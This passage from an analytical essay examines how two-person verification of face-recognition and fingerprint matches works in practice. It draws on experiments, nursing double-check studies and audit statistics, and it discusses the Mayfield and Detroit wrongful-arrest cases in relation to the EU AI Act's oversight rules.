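| One person working alone | 40% | 36% |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% |
| Both inspectors combined | 71% | 67% |

When the marks were hidden, the inspectors showed no sign of loafing. Two people who each searched as well as someone working alone, and whose misses were independent, would have found about 64 per cent between them. The pairs did slightly better.

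Visible marks did surprisingly little harm. An image without marks resembles an approved face match, because the first person looked and found nothing wrong. After seeing their partner get everything right for 240 images, the second inspectors still found 34 per cent of the letters in the unmarked images, compared with 36 per cent for people working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, Cymek chose the sample size to detect large differences, so the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

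Second inspectors who saw the first inspectors' marks spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than the first inspectors' 8.9 seconds. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, so much of the gap came from the first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their marks and seem to have searched longer as a result (p = 0.07 compared with people working alone). Permanently hiding the first verifier's answer from the second could remove this motivation. A provider can preserve it by showing the answer after the second verifier has recorded their own.

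Blinding may also lead to more wrong rejections. Second inspectors who saw their partner's marks made 0.4 false alarms over the whole experiment, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. In face matching, the equivalent mistake is seeing a difference between two pictures of the same man. A second verifier who knows a colleague has approved the match may be less likely to make that mistake. Cymek cites a mammography study with a similar trade-off, in which blinded second reading found marginally more cancers but caused slightly more false alarms.

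The contrast with the chemical plant suggests that blinding matters more when the second person is busy. A steward who verifies matches while also watching a wall of camera screens has more reason to rely on a colleague than an officer who does nothing else. But the experiments also differed in other ways. In the chemical plant, an alert did not identify which measurement was wrong, so confirming it meant checking them all, whereas a mark on an image showed the second inspector exactly where to look.

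### Nurses who double-check medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double check, the second nurse compares the drug and dose with the prescription without hearing what the first nurse found. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by saying "this is the 5 millilitres of paracetamol".

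At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The hospital's policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and included step-by-step instructions and a flow chart for doing one. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these doses (1 per cent) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5 per cent). For the other 231, they left out part of the check or did none.

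To count errors, a reviewer compared what the observers had seen with the patients' records, without knowing whether anyone had double-checked the dose. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except giving a medicine at the wrong time.

| Hospital policy on double-checking | Errors per 100 doses with a double check | Errors per 100 doses without a full double check |
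|---|---|---|
| Required | 72 | 71 |
| Optional | 29 | 37 |

Where the hospital required a double check, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with one than without, after adjustment for differences between the patients, nurses and circumstances. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, so the difference was not significant, but a modest benefit is possible. There were too few independent checks to measure their benefit.

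Where the check was optional, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower when nurses chose to do it, a significant difference. Less experienced nurses chose it more often, perhaps because they were unsure about the dose. A check prompted by doubt may get more attention than a routine one. But this was not a randomised trial, so the doses nurses chose to double-check may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

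The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital. These figures do not include the time her colleague spent looking for her.

The wider evidence is also weak. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies with figures on double-checking. They rated only three as good, and one of these measured only whether nurses followed the rules. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. They conclude that there is too little evidence to say that two nurses make fewer errors than one.

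This does not show that the second nurse is useless. One of the two good studies was a simulation that randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to a task with or without a required double check. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. With a double check, 33 per cent of the pairs noticed the wrong dose and all of them noticed the wrong drug, compared with 9 per cent and 54 per cent without one. The difference for the dose was not statistically significant, but with so few pairs even a large benefit could fail to reach significance. The two groups also handled different drugs, which makes the comparison less reliable. In the other good study, at a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56 per cent lower when nurses double-checked.

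A much larger trial on geriatric wards in Australia, with 129,234 doses, found 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one. It relied on charts and incident reports, which miss many errors. Its error rates are far lower than those in the Sydney study, where observers watched the nurses.

The simulation also gives some direct support for independence. Pairs found both planted mistakes more often with independent checks than with primed ones, but the numbers were small, and nurses who chose to check independently may have been more careful anyway.

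The US-based Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) still recommends independent double checks if hospitals use them selectively. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* accepts that there are too few high-quality studies but objects to Koyama and colleagues' conclusion. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* warns that hospitals often add a second check as a quick fix for a badly designed system. A football club could make the same mistake by adding a second verifier when the problem is blurred camera images.

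#### Why independence is hard to keep

A second nurse's check can lose its independence even when nobody deliberately breaks a rule. On one chemotherapy unit, the second nurse had a checklist covering the label, the doctor's order and the infusion pump's settings. She tended to compare all three for each item before writing down its value, so she already knew what the pump should show when she looked at it. According to Koyama and colleagues, knowing who did the first check can also influence the second nurse, who may trust an experienced colleague or hesitate to correct a senior one.

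*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists further practical obstacles: frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that a check is unnecessary. It also warns that a record of a completed check does not prove that the second nurse checked independently.

A pair can also go through the steps and miss the mistake. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong without recognising the error.

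Blind verification is easier to enforce for face matches than on a hospital ward. Two nurses usually stand beside the same patient, whereas software can send pictures to two officers in different buildings and withhold each one's answer from the other, though it cannot stop them from telephoning each other. Blind verification also goes beyond what the word "separately" in the AI Act clearly requires.

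### Making each person answer for their own judgment

Blinding keeps a verifier from copying a colleague, but it doesn't give either of them a reason to look carefully, which personal accountability might. In a thesis on accountability in work with automation, Wilkins cites studies by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) and by Shah and Bliss (2017) as evidence that accountability can improve performance. Wilkins also cites research that found accountability can reduce some biases and encourage more complex thinking. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had already tried accountability as a remedy for automation bias with two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

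The results with professionals were less simple. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

This difference does not prove that feeling accountable made the pilots more careful, because conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, whatever their employer tells them. A police force therefore should not expect much from a notice saying that verifiers are personally responsible for each match. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, expecting individual results did keep the Berlin pairs checking, and a force can provide such results if it has cases with known answers.

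Mosier and colleagues also report that, when explaining their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. A verifier who has to justify an approval a week later may sincerely describe a scar that neither picture shows. This is a good argument for recording reasons while the pictures are still on the screen.

### A blind procedure for one candidate match

Suppose the club's software again proposes a season-ticket holder as the man who threw the flare. It randomly assigns two trained people to check the identification, excluding the operator who ran the search, and tells neither verifier who the other is. Random assignment makes it harder to choose a colleague who approves everything, and anonymity reduces deference to a senior colleague. The evidence for these measures comes from bribery games and hospitals rather than from face matching. Assignment takes seconds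 when two people are free, but on a busy evening the club may have to wait or use outside verifiers, as Recital 73 allows.

Each verifier receives the original footage, the still and the database photograph, but not the similarity score, the man's record or the other verifier's answer. Before answering, each marks the features that decided their answer, such as an earlobe that differs, and records how certain they are. The evidence for hiding the colleague's answer comes mainly from the chemical plant and the simulation with nurses, but the experiment with mammogram-like images suggests that the benefit may be small. Marking features protects against invented memories, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain. If comparing the pictures takes three minutes and marking the features takes one, the two verifiers need eight minutes of work in total.

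Separate verifiers can work at the same time because neither has to wait for the other's answer. The club could have a result after four minutes, which weakens the argument that two people are too slow for an emergency. However, the second person then also judges matches that the first rejects. This adds 45 cases, or three hours of work, for every 100 candidates if half are false and the error rates match the earlier examples (20 per cent of false matches wrongly confirmed and 10 per cent of correct ones wrongly rejected).

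When both have answered, the software compares the results almost instantly and allows action if both approved. It then shows each verifier the other's answer and marks, so each knows beforehand that a colleague will see their work. They may then discuss the case, but the log should keep their original answers. Discussion helped Dowsett and Burton's students judge faces, whereas in the Munich bribery game the chance to reconsider let corrupt officials win over honest ones. A cautious club could let discussion turn an approval into a rejection but not the reverse.

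If the verifiers disagree, the club can reject the match or ask a third person, who also works blind. The table uses the error rates above and assumes that errors are independent and each judgment takes four minutes.

| Procedure for 100 candidates, 50 of them false | Working time | Wrong confirmations | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 6 h 40 min | 10 | 5 |
| Two blind verifiers, with rejection if they disagree | 13 h 20 min | 2 | 9.5 |
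| Two blind verifiers, with a third deciding if they disagree | 15 h | 5.2 | 1.4 |

Asking a third person to settle disputed matches produces fewer errors of both kinds than using a single verifier, but more than twice as many wrong confirmations as rejecting every disputed match. The club should reject disputed matches if it plans to ban somebody. Police looking for an abducted child have a better reason to ask a third person. A third person who receives only disputed cases will guess that the others disagreed, so the software should sometimes send her cases on which they agreed.

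These figures are optimistic, because blinding does not make a close lookalike any easier to recognise.

### An audit with 100 known false matches

The known false matches that an organisation adds to its verifiers' queue should be realistic. To create one, it could remove a volunteer's photograph from the database, search for that volunteer, and keep the most similar face. That face is certain to be a false match, and it is the kind of lookalike that a real search produces.

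Suppose a verifier wrongly confirms 20 of 100 such matches. The best estimate of her error rate is 20 per cent, but another 100 cases would probably give a somewhat different result. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.04

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 12 to 28 per cent, about two standard errors either way. The audit can therefore show that she is far from perfect, but it can't reliably distinguish her from a colleague who wrongly confirms 15 per cent.

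Suppose a second verifier judges the same 100 matches and also wrongly confirms 20. If the two verifiers' errors are independent, they should share about four mistakes. If they share 12, the second verifier has stopped only eight of the first verifier's 20 mistakes instead of about 16.

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for 12 shared mistakes, because two verifiers whose errors were independent would share that many or more less than once in 100,000 audits. They would share eight or more about twice in 100 audits, and seven or more about six times. With 100 cases, the organisation can therefore detect a strong link between two verifiers' errors but will often miss a weak one.

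A strong link could mean that the verifiers are copying each other or that the same lookalikes fool everyone. To find out which, the organisation can give the 100 cases to two people at another site who have never met. If they also share about 12 mistakes, the pictures are probably the problem, and finding different evidence, such as ticket records, would help more than separating the verifiers further. If they share only four or five, the organisation should look at how the original pair works together.

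The organisation can also test blinding directly by hiding the first answer in a random half of the test cases and showing it in the other half. Some of the first answers must be wrong approvals so that the organisation can see whether the second person follows them.

The organisation also needs to know how people perform when nobody else will check their work. The verifier who made 20 mistakes knew that she had a colleague and may have relaxed. She might have made only 12 alone, in which case the second verifier added nothing. Comparing one verifier with two requires more cases. With about 330 false matches for each arrangement, the organisation would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in wrong confirmations from 20 per cent with one person to 12 per cent with two.

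A verifier who rejects everything would score perfectly on an audit with only false matches, so the organisation should add known correct matches too. With 100 of each and four minutes per judgment, two verifiers need almost 27 hours between them, or about half an hour a week over a year.

#### Testing oversight instead of ticking boxes

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways for auditors to assess human oversight under the AI Act. With a checklist, they might ask whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, they would measure whether overseers notice and correct wrong outputs. A checklist takes little effort, but auditors who use one can certify oversight that does not work.

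The children's hospital in Sydney illustrates this danger. An auditor with a checklist would have found a detailed policy, a flow chart and two nurses at almost every required check. The auditor would have had to watch the nurses to discover that 99 per cent of these doses did not get the independent check the policy required.

Results alone can be misleading too. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, participants identified or avoided a median of six out of eight problems but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check. An organisation that looked only at the first figure might credit the double check for what individual staff achieved without it. An audit of face matches should therefore record each person's answers as well as the final decision.

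Langer and colleagues acknowledge that empirical tests are expensive. The tests require people who can design experiments, the results may not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff. Laux noted that fairness also lacks an agreed correct answer to test against, but tests that use known false matches avoid this problem.

Cost remains a serious obstacle for a small club that sees only 30 matches a year and could not reasonably be expected to run hundreds of tests on two part-time stewards. The software's provider could run the main experiment once with verifiers from several clubs, and each club could then use a short checklist and a few test cases to see whether its own staff follow the same procedure. This would be one form of the combination that Langer and colleagues suggest, in which auditors test empirically when a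 checklist does not give a clear enough answer.

They also warn that organisations can defend almost any form of oversight after the fact as the best possible. A club should therefore decide before the audit what result would make it change its procedure. For example, it could commit to replacing the pair or seeking other evidence if two verifiers each make 20 mistakes in 100 test cases and share eight or more.

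## What happened when several people confirmed a police match

Most public evidence on how several people check a police match comes from mistakes that ended in an arrest. One of the best documented mistakes involved a fingerprint, but it began much like a false face match. A computer searched a huge database and returned a very similar print, and several trained people agreed that it matched.

### Brandon Mayfield and the Madrid fingerprint

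On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI through Interpol. An FBI examiner marked the print's features and searched databases holding the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager. The examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's and stopped comparing the other candidates.

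*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2006) reconstructs who else examined the fingerprint and what they knew.

| Who looked | What they knew beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First examiner | The computer had proposed 20 candidates | Identified Mayfield |
| Verifier | A colleague had identified Mayfield | Confirmed |
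| Unit chief | Both colleagues had identified Mayfield | Agreed, without a complete examination of his own |
| Two other examiners, informally | At least one knew of the identification | Both noticed differences but did not finish comparing |
| Another unit chief, for a "peer review" | The finished report | Checked only its format and required contents |
| Expert appointed by the court | He was reviewing an FBI identification | Confirmed |

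The first examiner and the unit chief influenced each other from the start. Before finishing his comparison, the examiner asked the chief to look at the two prints on the screen, and the chief said the match looked good. The chief then chose the verifier, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience. The chief later admitted that his high regard for both men had biased his review.

The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's finger. The first examiner attributed this to a separate touch, and the unit chief accepted the explanation although that area had worried him from the beginning. One of the two informal viewers disagreed with it and might have mentioned his concerns in passing, but he had no formal vote, so his doubts did not stop the identification.

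On 13 April, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had compared the prints with a negative result. Two days later, without asking why, its examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, the court's expert also attributed the print to him. The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched it to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. If the Spanish police had been able to veto the match, the case against Mayfield would have lost its main basis more than three weeks before his arrest.

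#### Why the confirmations failed

Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so the search could only return other people with similar prints. Mayfield's print had up to ten features in nearly the same arrangement as Daoud's. Once the examiners noticed this, they began to "find" details in the blurred Madrid print that they had seen in Mayfield's, which the Office of the Inspector General calls circular reasoning. They believed at least 15 points matched, but five of these were at most distortions or breaks in the print.

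It did not find enough evidence that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had swayed the verifier, who declined an interview and had not recorded his reasoning. It also gave weight to the fact that the court's expert, who had no colleague in the laboratory to contradict, made the same mistake. This argument is only partly convincing. The expert did not work for the FBI, but he presumably knew what its examiners had concluded, so his check was no more blind than the verifier's. His mistake does show that bringing in an outsider may not be enough when the prints are very similar.

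The examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they identified him. By the time of the Spanish result, they knew this and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. The Office of the Inspector General concludes that this knowledge probably contributed to their failure to reconsider the identification properly. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising.

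### What the FBI changed

In 2004, FBI examiners could choose who verified their work. If the verifier refused to confirm an identification, a supervisor could ask someone else without recording the refusal. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), from the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes a stricter system in which a supervisor chooses the verifier, who must analyse the prints independently and document the work on unmarked photographs. To make circular reasoning harder, examiners must also record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's.

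Ordinary verifiers still knew the first examiner's conclusion, but the FBI added blind verification for cases in which examiners reached a conclusion about only one print. A single identification like Mayfield's now needed both an ordinary verifier and a blind one. The blind verifier came from a different team and received photographs, because screen images could have revealed that the computer had proposed a match. Blind verifiers also received some cases in which the first examiner had excluded the suspect or reached no conclusion, so they could not assume that the prints matched. Examiners said they could not guess the first examiner's answer.

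The FBI did not adopt a proposal to include decoy pairs of non-matching prints in a small share of verifications. Its staff had tried to create realistic decoys and found it difficult and slow. They may be easier to create for faces, by searching for volunteers as in the audit described earlier.

The FBI also kept a dispute procedure that could weaken the verifier's veto. The two examiners first discussed the case to try to reach agreement, and if they could not, it went to more senior staff. The Office of the Inspector General had warned in 2006 that a verifier might be "talked into" agreement, and had suggested that new examiners start again instead. As a partial safeguard, the FBI required blind verification of any identification reached after such a dispute.

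These changes might have saved Mayfield, but that is far from certain. A blind verifier would not have heard the theory of a separate touch and might have taken the mismatch in the upper left more seriously, but she would still have seen up to ten features that appeared to match.

### Detroit's required checks and its three known wrongful arrests

Detroit's police bought face recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. The first policy, approved in 2019, required analysts to verify any match and get a supervisor's approval. The text published by the Detroit Police Department (2020) specified that an examiner who found a lead had to corroborate it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and that all of them had to sign.

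Face recognition has led to three known misidentification cases in Detroit, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The people arrested were Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff.

No formal two-person rule seems to have protected Williams, whom police wrongly accused of shoplifting. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which helped to represent him, reports that the city had no face recognition policy when police used the technology in his case. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police told a local radio station that officers were following only general policies when they arrested him. The police said they later created a specific policy with "three independent sign offs".

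It is unclear who checked the match before Oliver's arrest. Both men settled their lawsuits, so there was no trial to establish how carefully anyone had compared the faces. BridgeDetroit's *10 things Detroiters should know about DPD's facial recognition policy* notes that the police could not have used face recognition in either case under the later policy, which limits it to certain serious crimes. This limit would have prevented both mistakes even without another verifier.

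Woodruff's arrest is therefore the only one of the three that clearly followed a check by several people.

### How a false match led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest

On 29 January 2023, a man in Detroit reported that someone had stolen his car at gunpoint after he spent time with a woman he did not know. The next day, a woman returned his phone to a petrol station, where a camera recorded her. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes what the police did with the recording.

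An investigator ran a search on 2 February with an image from the footage. The software returned 73 candidates, and he narrowed them down to Woodruff. A crime analyst peer-reviewed this lead and a manager confirmed it. These were the main checks that police policy required, but all three people were wrong about the match. It is unclear how closely the analyst and the manager compared the faces, but both were reviewing a candidate whom a colleague had already chosen. The same procedure might well satisfy the AI Act's two-person rule, unless national law exempted the police from it.

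#### Errors after the match

A false match need not end in an arrest if the police treat it only as a lead. In Woodruff's case, they tested the match with a photo line-up on 3 February. The victim looked at photographs of several women and chose Woodruff's. He said he recognised her from the hours he had spent with the suspect.

Woodruff's resemblance to the woman in the footage could mislead both the analysts and the witness, even though his answer seemed to be new evidence because he had met the suspect and they had not. The software had selected her for that resemblance. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) argues that this made the line-up suggestive, since an algorithm had picked Woodruff for her likeness while a person had picked the other five women by hand. A witness with only a vague memory is likely to choose the face that looks most like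 the suspect.

The line-up used a police photograph of the woman from 2015, not the one the software had found. A different photograph could not remove her resemblance to the suspect, and an eight-year-old one gave the victim less chance to notice how she differed from the suspect in 2023. The investigating officer, who knew which woman was the suspect, had not chosen the photographs but was present at the line-up.

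Meanwhile, the police had evidence pointing to someone else. The victim had said the woman called herself Trinidad. Officers had arrested a man driving the stolen car, and when they showed him a picture of the suspected accomplice, he also called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. Tracing her through Facebook could have tested the match without relying on Woodruff's face.

A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the arrest. They had to decide whether the police had enough evidence, which is a different task from comparing faces. If they trusted the line-up, all three could do their jobs carefully and still miss the original mistake.

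Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February. The investigating officer realised immediately that they had the wrong woman, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the footage was not. Woodruff also had a large tattoo that did not match the suspect's description. The officer tried to reach the prosecutor and told a magistrate about the mistake, but could not cancel the warrant herself. Woodruff was released that evening, but the charges remained until 7 March.

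Woodruff sued, and in August 2025 the judge ruled in favour of the investigating officer. Michigan Public (2025) reports that, according to the ruling, the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. The officer was the only remaining defendant, so the decision does not cover the people who had confirmed the match. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

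### Detroit's rules after the arrests

The changes since Woodruff's arrest mostly concern what happens after analysts confirm a match. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023), revised that August, requires two commanding officers to approve in writing any arrest or warrant request in a case involving a face recognition lead.

Williams's settlement with the city added further limits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the settlement and lets the court enforce it for four years. The police may no longer request a warrant based on a face match and a line-up without other reliable evidence. They also need an independent reason to suspect someone before putting that person's photograph in a line-up. These rules address the main weakness in Woodruff's case, where the line-up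 could repeat the software's mistake.

The line-up must be double-blind, so the officer who shows the photographs must not know which person is the suspect. The witness sees the photographs one at a time. Detroit does not require similar precautions when its own analysts compare faces. The Detroit Police Department (2024) says a second analyst reviews the result only if the first has found a possible candidate, and a supervisor then reviews it if the second analyst agrees. The second analyst can therefore tell what the first one concluded just from receiving the case.

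| | FBI fingerprints in 2004 | FBI fingerprints in 2011 | Detroit face matches in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to confirm an identification or lead | Examiner and verifier | Examiner and verifier, plus a blind verifier for a single identification | Two examiners and a supervisor |
| Did the second person know the first answer? | Yes | The ordinary verifier did, but the blind verifier did not | Yes |
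| What happened if they disagreed? | A supervisor or unit chief resolved the dispute | The examiners tried to agree, then went to senior staff | The lead did not go to the supervisor for approval |

Detroit required more signatures than the FBI did in 2004, but its second check resembles the FBI's old system more than the blind one. A supervisor could easily blind the second analyst by mixing in some rejected candidates. The city's face examiners already receive FBI training, according to the Detroit Police Department (2025).

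The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the new rules the best in the nation for police forces that insist on using face recognition. That is reasonable for the rules on arrests, since police can no longer arrest someone based only on a match and a line-up. It is harder to justify for the rules on comparing faces, because the first analyst's choice may still influence the second analyst.

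### Why wrongful arrests do not reveal the error rate

If two people must approve a match, both will have approved it in every wrongful arrest that complies with the rule. The second person will therefore always seem to catch nothing in a collection of these arrests. When the second person rejects a false match, the police arrest nobody and there is usually no lawsuit.

Suppose that the first examiner in Northport approves 100 false matches over several years, and the second stops 97. In Southport, the first examiner approves only three false matches, and the second approves all three. If every match that both approve leads to an arrest, each city has three wrongful arrests. Nobody could tell from the court cases that the second examiner prevented 97 wrongful arrests in Northport and none in Southport.

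Court cases also leave out many false matches that two people approved. An investigator may find an alibi before making an arrest, or a defendant may never learn that the police used face recognition. A Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 criminal cases in 15 states, cited by the ACLU, found that authorities routinely failed to disclose its use to defendants. Detroit's three known misidentification cases are therefore a minimum count of the false matches its analysts approved.

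#### What the available numbers show

In Woodruff's case, the first reviewer rejected 72 of the 73 candidates from one search. This is little evidence of his accuracy, because the footage showed only one woman, so apart from duplicate photographs, at least 72 candidates had to be wrong. A more useful figure would be how often a second analyst rejects the candidate the first selected, but neither Detroit nor the FBI appears to publish it.

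The FBI's experience before the Mayfield case suggests that verifiers very rarely refused to confirm a match. The unit chief told the Office of the Inspector General that he had never had to resolve a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since taking charge in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. If it had made 3,000 and verifiers had refused one in 1,000, we would expect about three disputes. Other supervisors may have settled some, and examiners may have been more cautious because they expected a second check. But verifiers may also have been reluctant to disagree, and supervisors could replace a verifier who refused without recording the refusal.

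After the Mayfield case, the FBI re-examined 16 other fingerprint identifications based on searches with digital images. New examiners, who did not know the original conclusions, confirmed all 16. This is only mildly reassuring, because even if one identification in ten were wrong, a random sample of 16 would contain no mistakes almost one time in five. The sample was also a poor test for similar errors, because the Office of the Inspector General found that the digital image had not caused the Mayfield error. The Office recommended considering a review of cases that, like Mayfield's, rested on a single print found through a computer search.

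By 2011, the FBI laboratory reported that it had issued no reports with known fingerprint errors since the Mayfield case. But a wrong identification can remain unknown if nobody finds the true source of the print. The Spanish police discovered the mistake about Mayfield partly because they found Daoud's documents after several suspects blew themselves up in an apartment. Most investigations will not provide such a clear correction.

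Detroit used face recognition nine times in 2025, according to Biometric Update. That was 91 per cent less than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. Even if one search in 20 led to a wrongful arrest, nine searches would have a 63 per cent chance of producing none. A fall in wrongful arrests could therefore come from fewer searches rather than better verification. The stricter rules on other evidence could also prevent arrests even if analysts remained just as likely to approve a false match.

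#### Counts that would separate the two reviewers

Detroit's settlement requires the police to report weekly to a civilian board on how many face recognition searches they ran and how many produced leads. They must also audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads from 2017 to August 2023. The audit can reveal weak cases that never led to a lawsuit, but it covers only leads that analysts had approved, so it cannot show how many false matches a second analyst stopped.

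Detroit's weekly count of searches that produced no lead combines several outcomes. The first analyst may have found no plausible face, the second may have rejected the first analyst's candidate, or the supervisor may have refused approval. Detroit could report these separately without naming suspects. It could also count how often the two commanding officers refuse an arrest, because the lead form already has boxes for "approved" and "denied". The FBI could count disagreements between its fingerprint examiners, because the rules it adopted in 2011 require examiners to record disputed verifications in the case file.

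The second analyst may reject the right person, so not every rejection is a caught error. If Detroit's second analysts rejected 20 of 100 leads, and later evidence showed that 15 of those 20 people were innocent and five were the suspects, the second check would have prevented 15 wrong confirmations but discarded five correct leads. The police would also need to follow up the 80 approved leads to find the false matches that both analysts missed. Cases in which nobody establishes who was in the picture should stay in a separate group, because counting them as correct would make the analysts look more accurate than they are.
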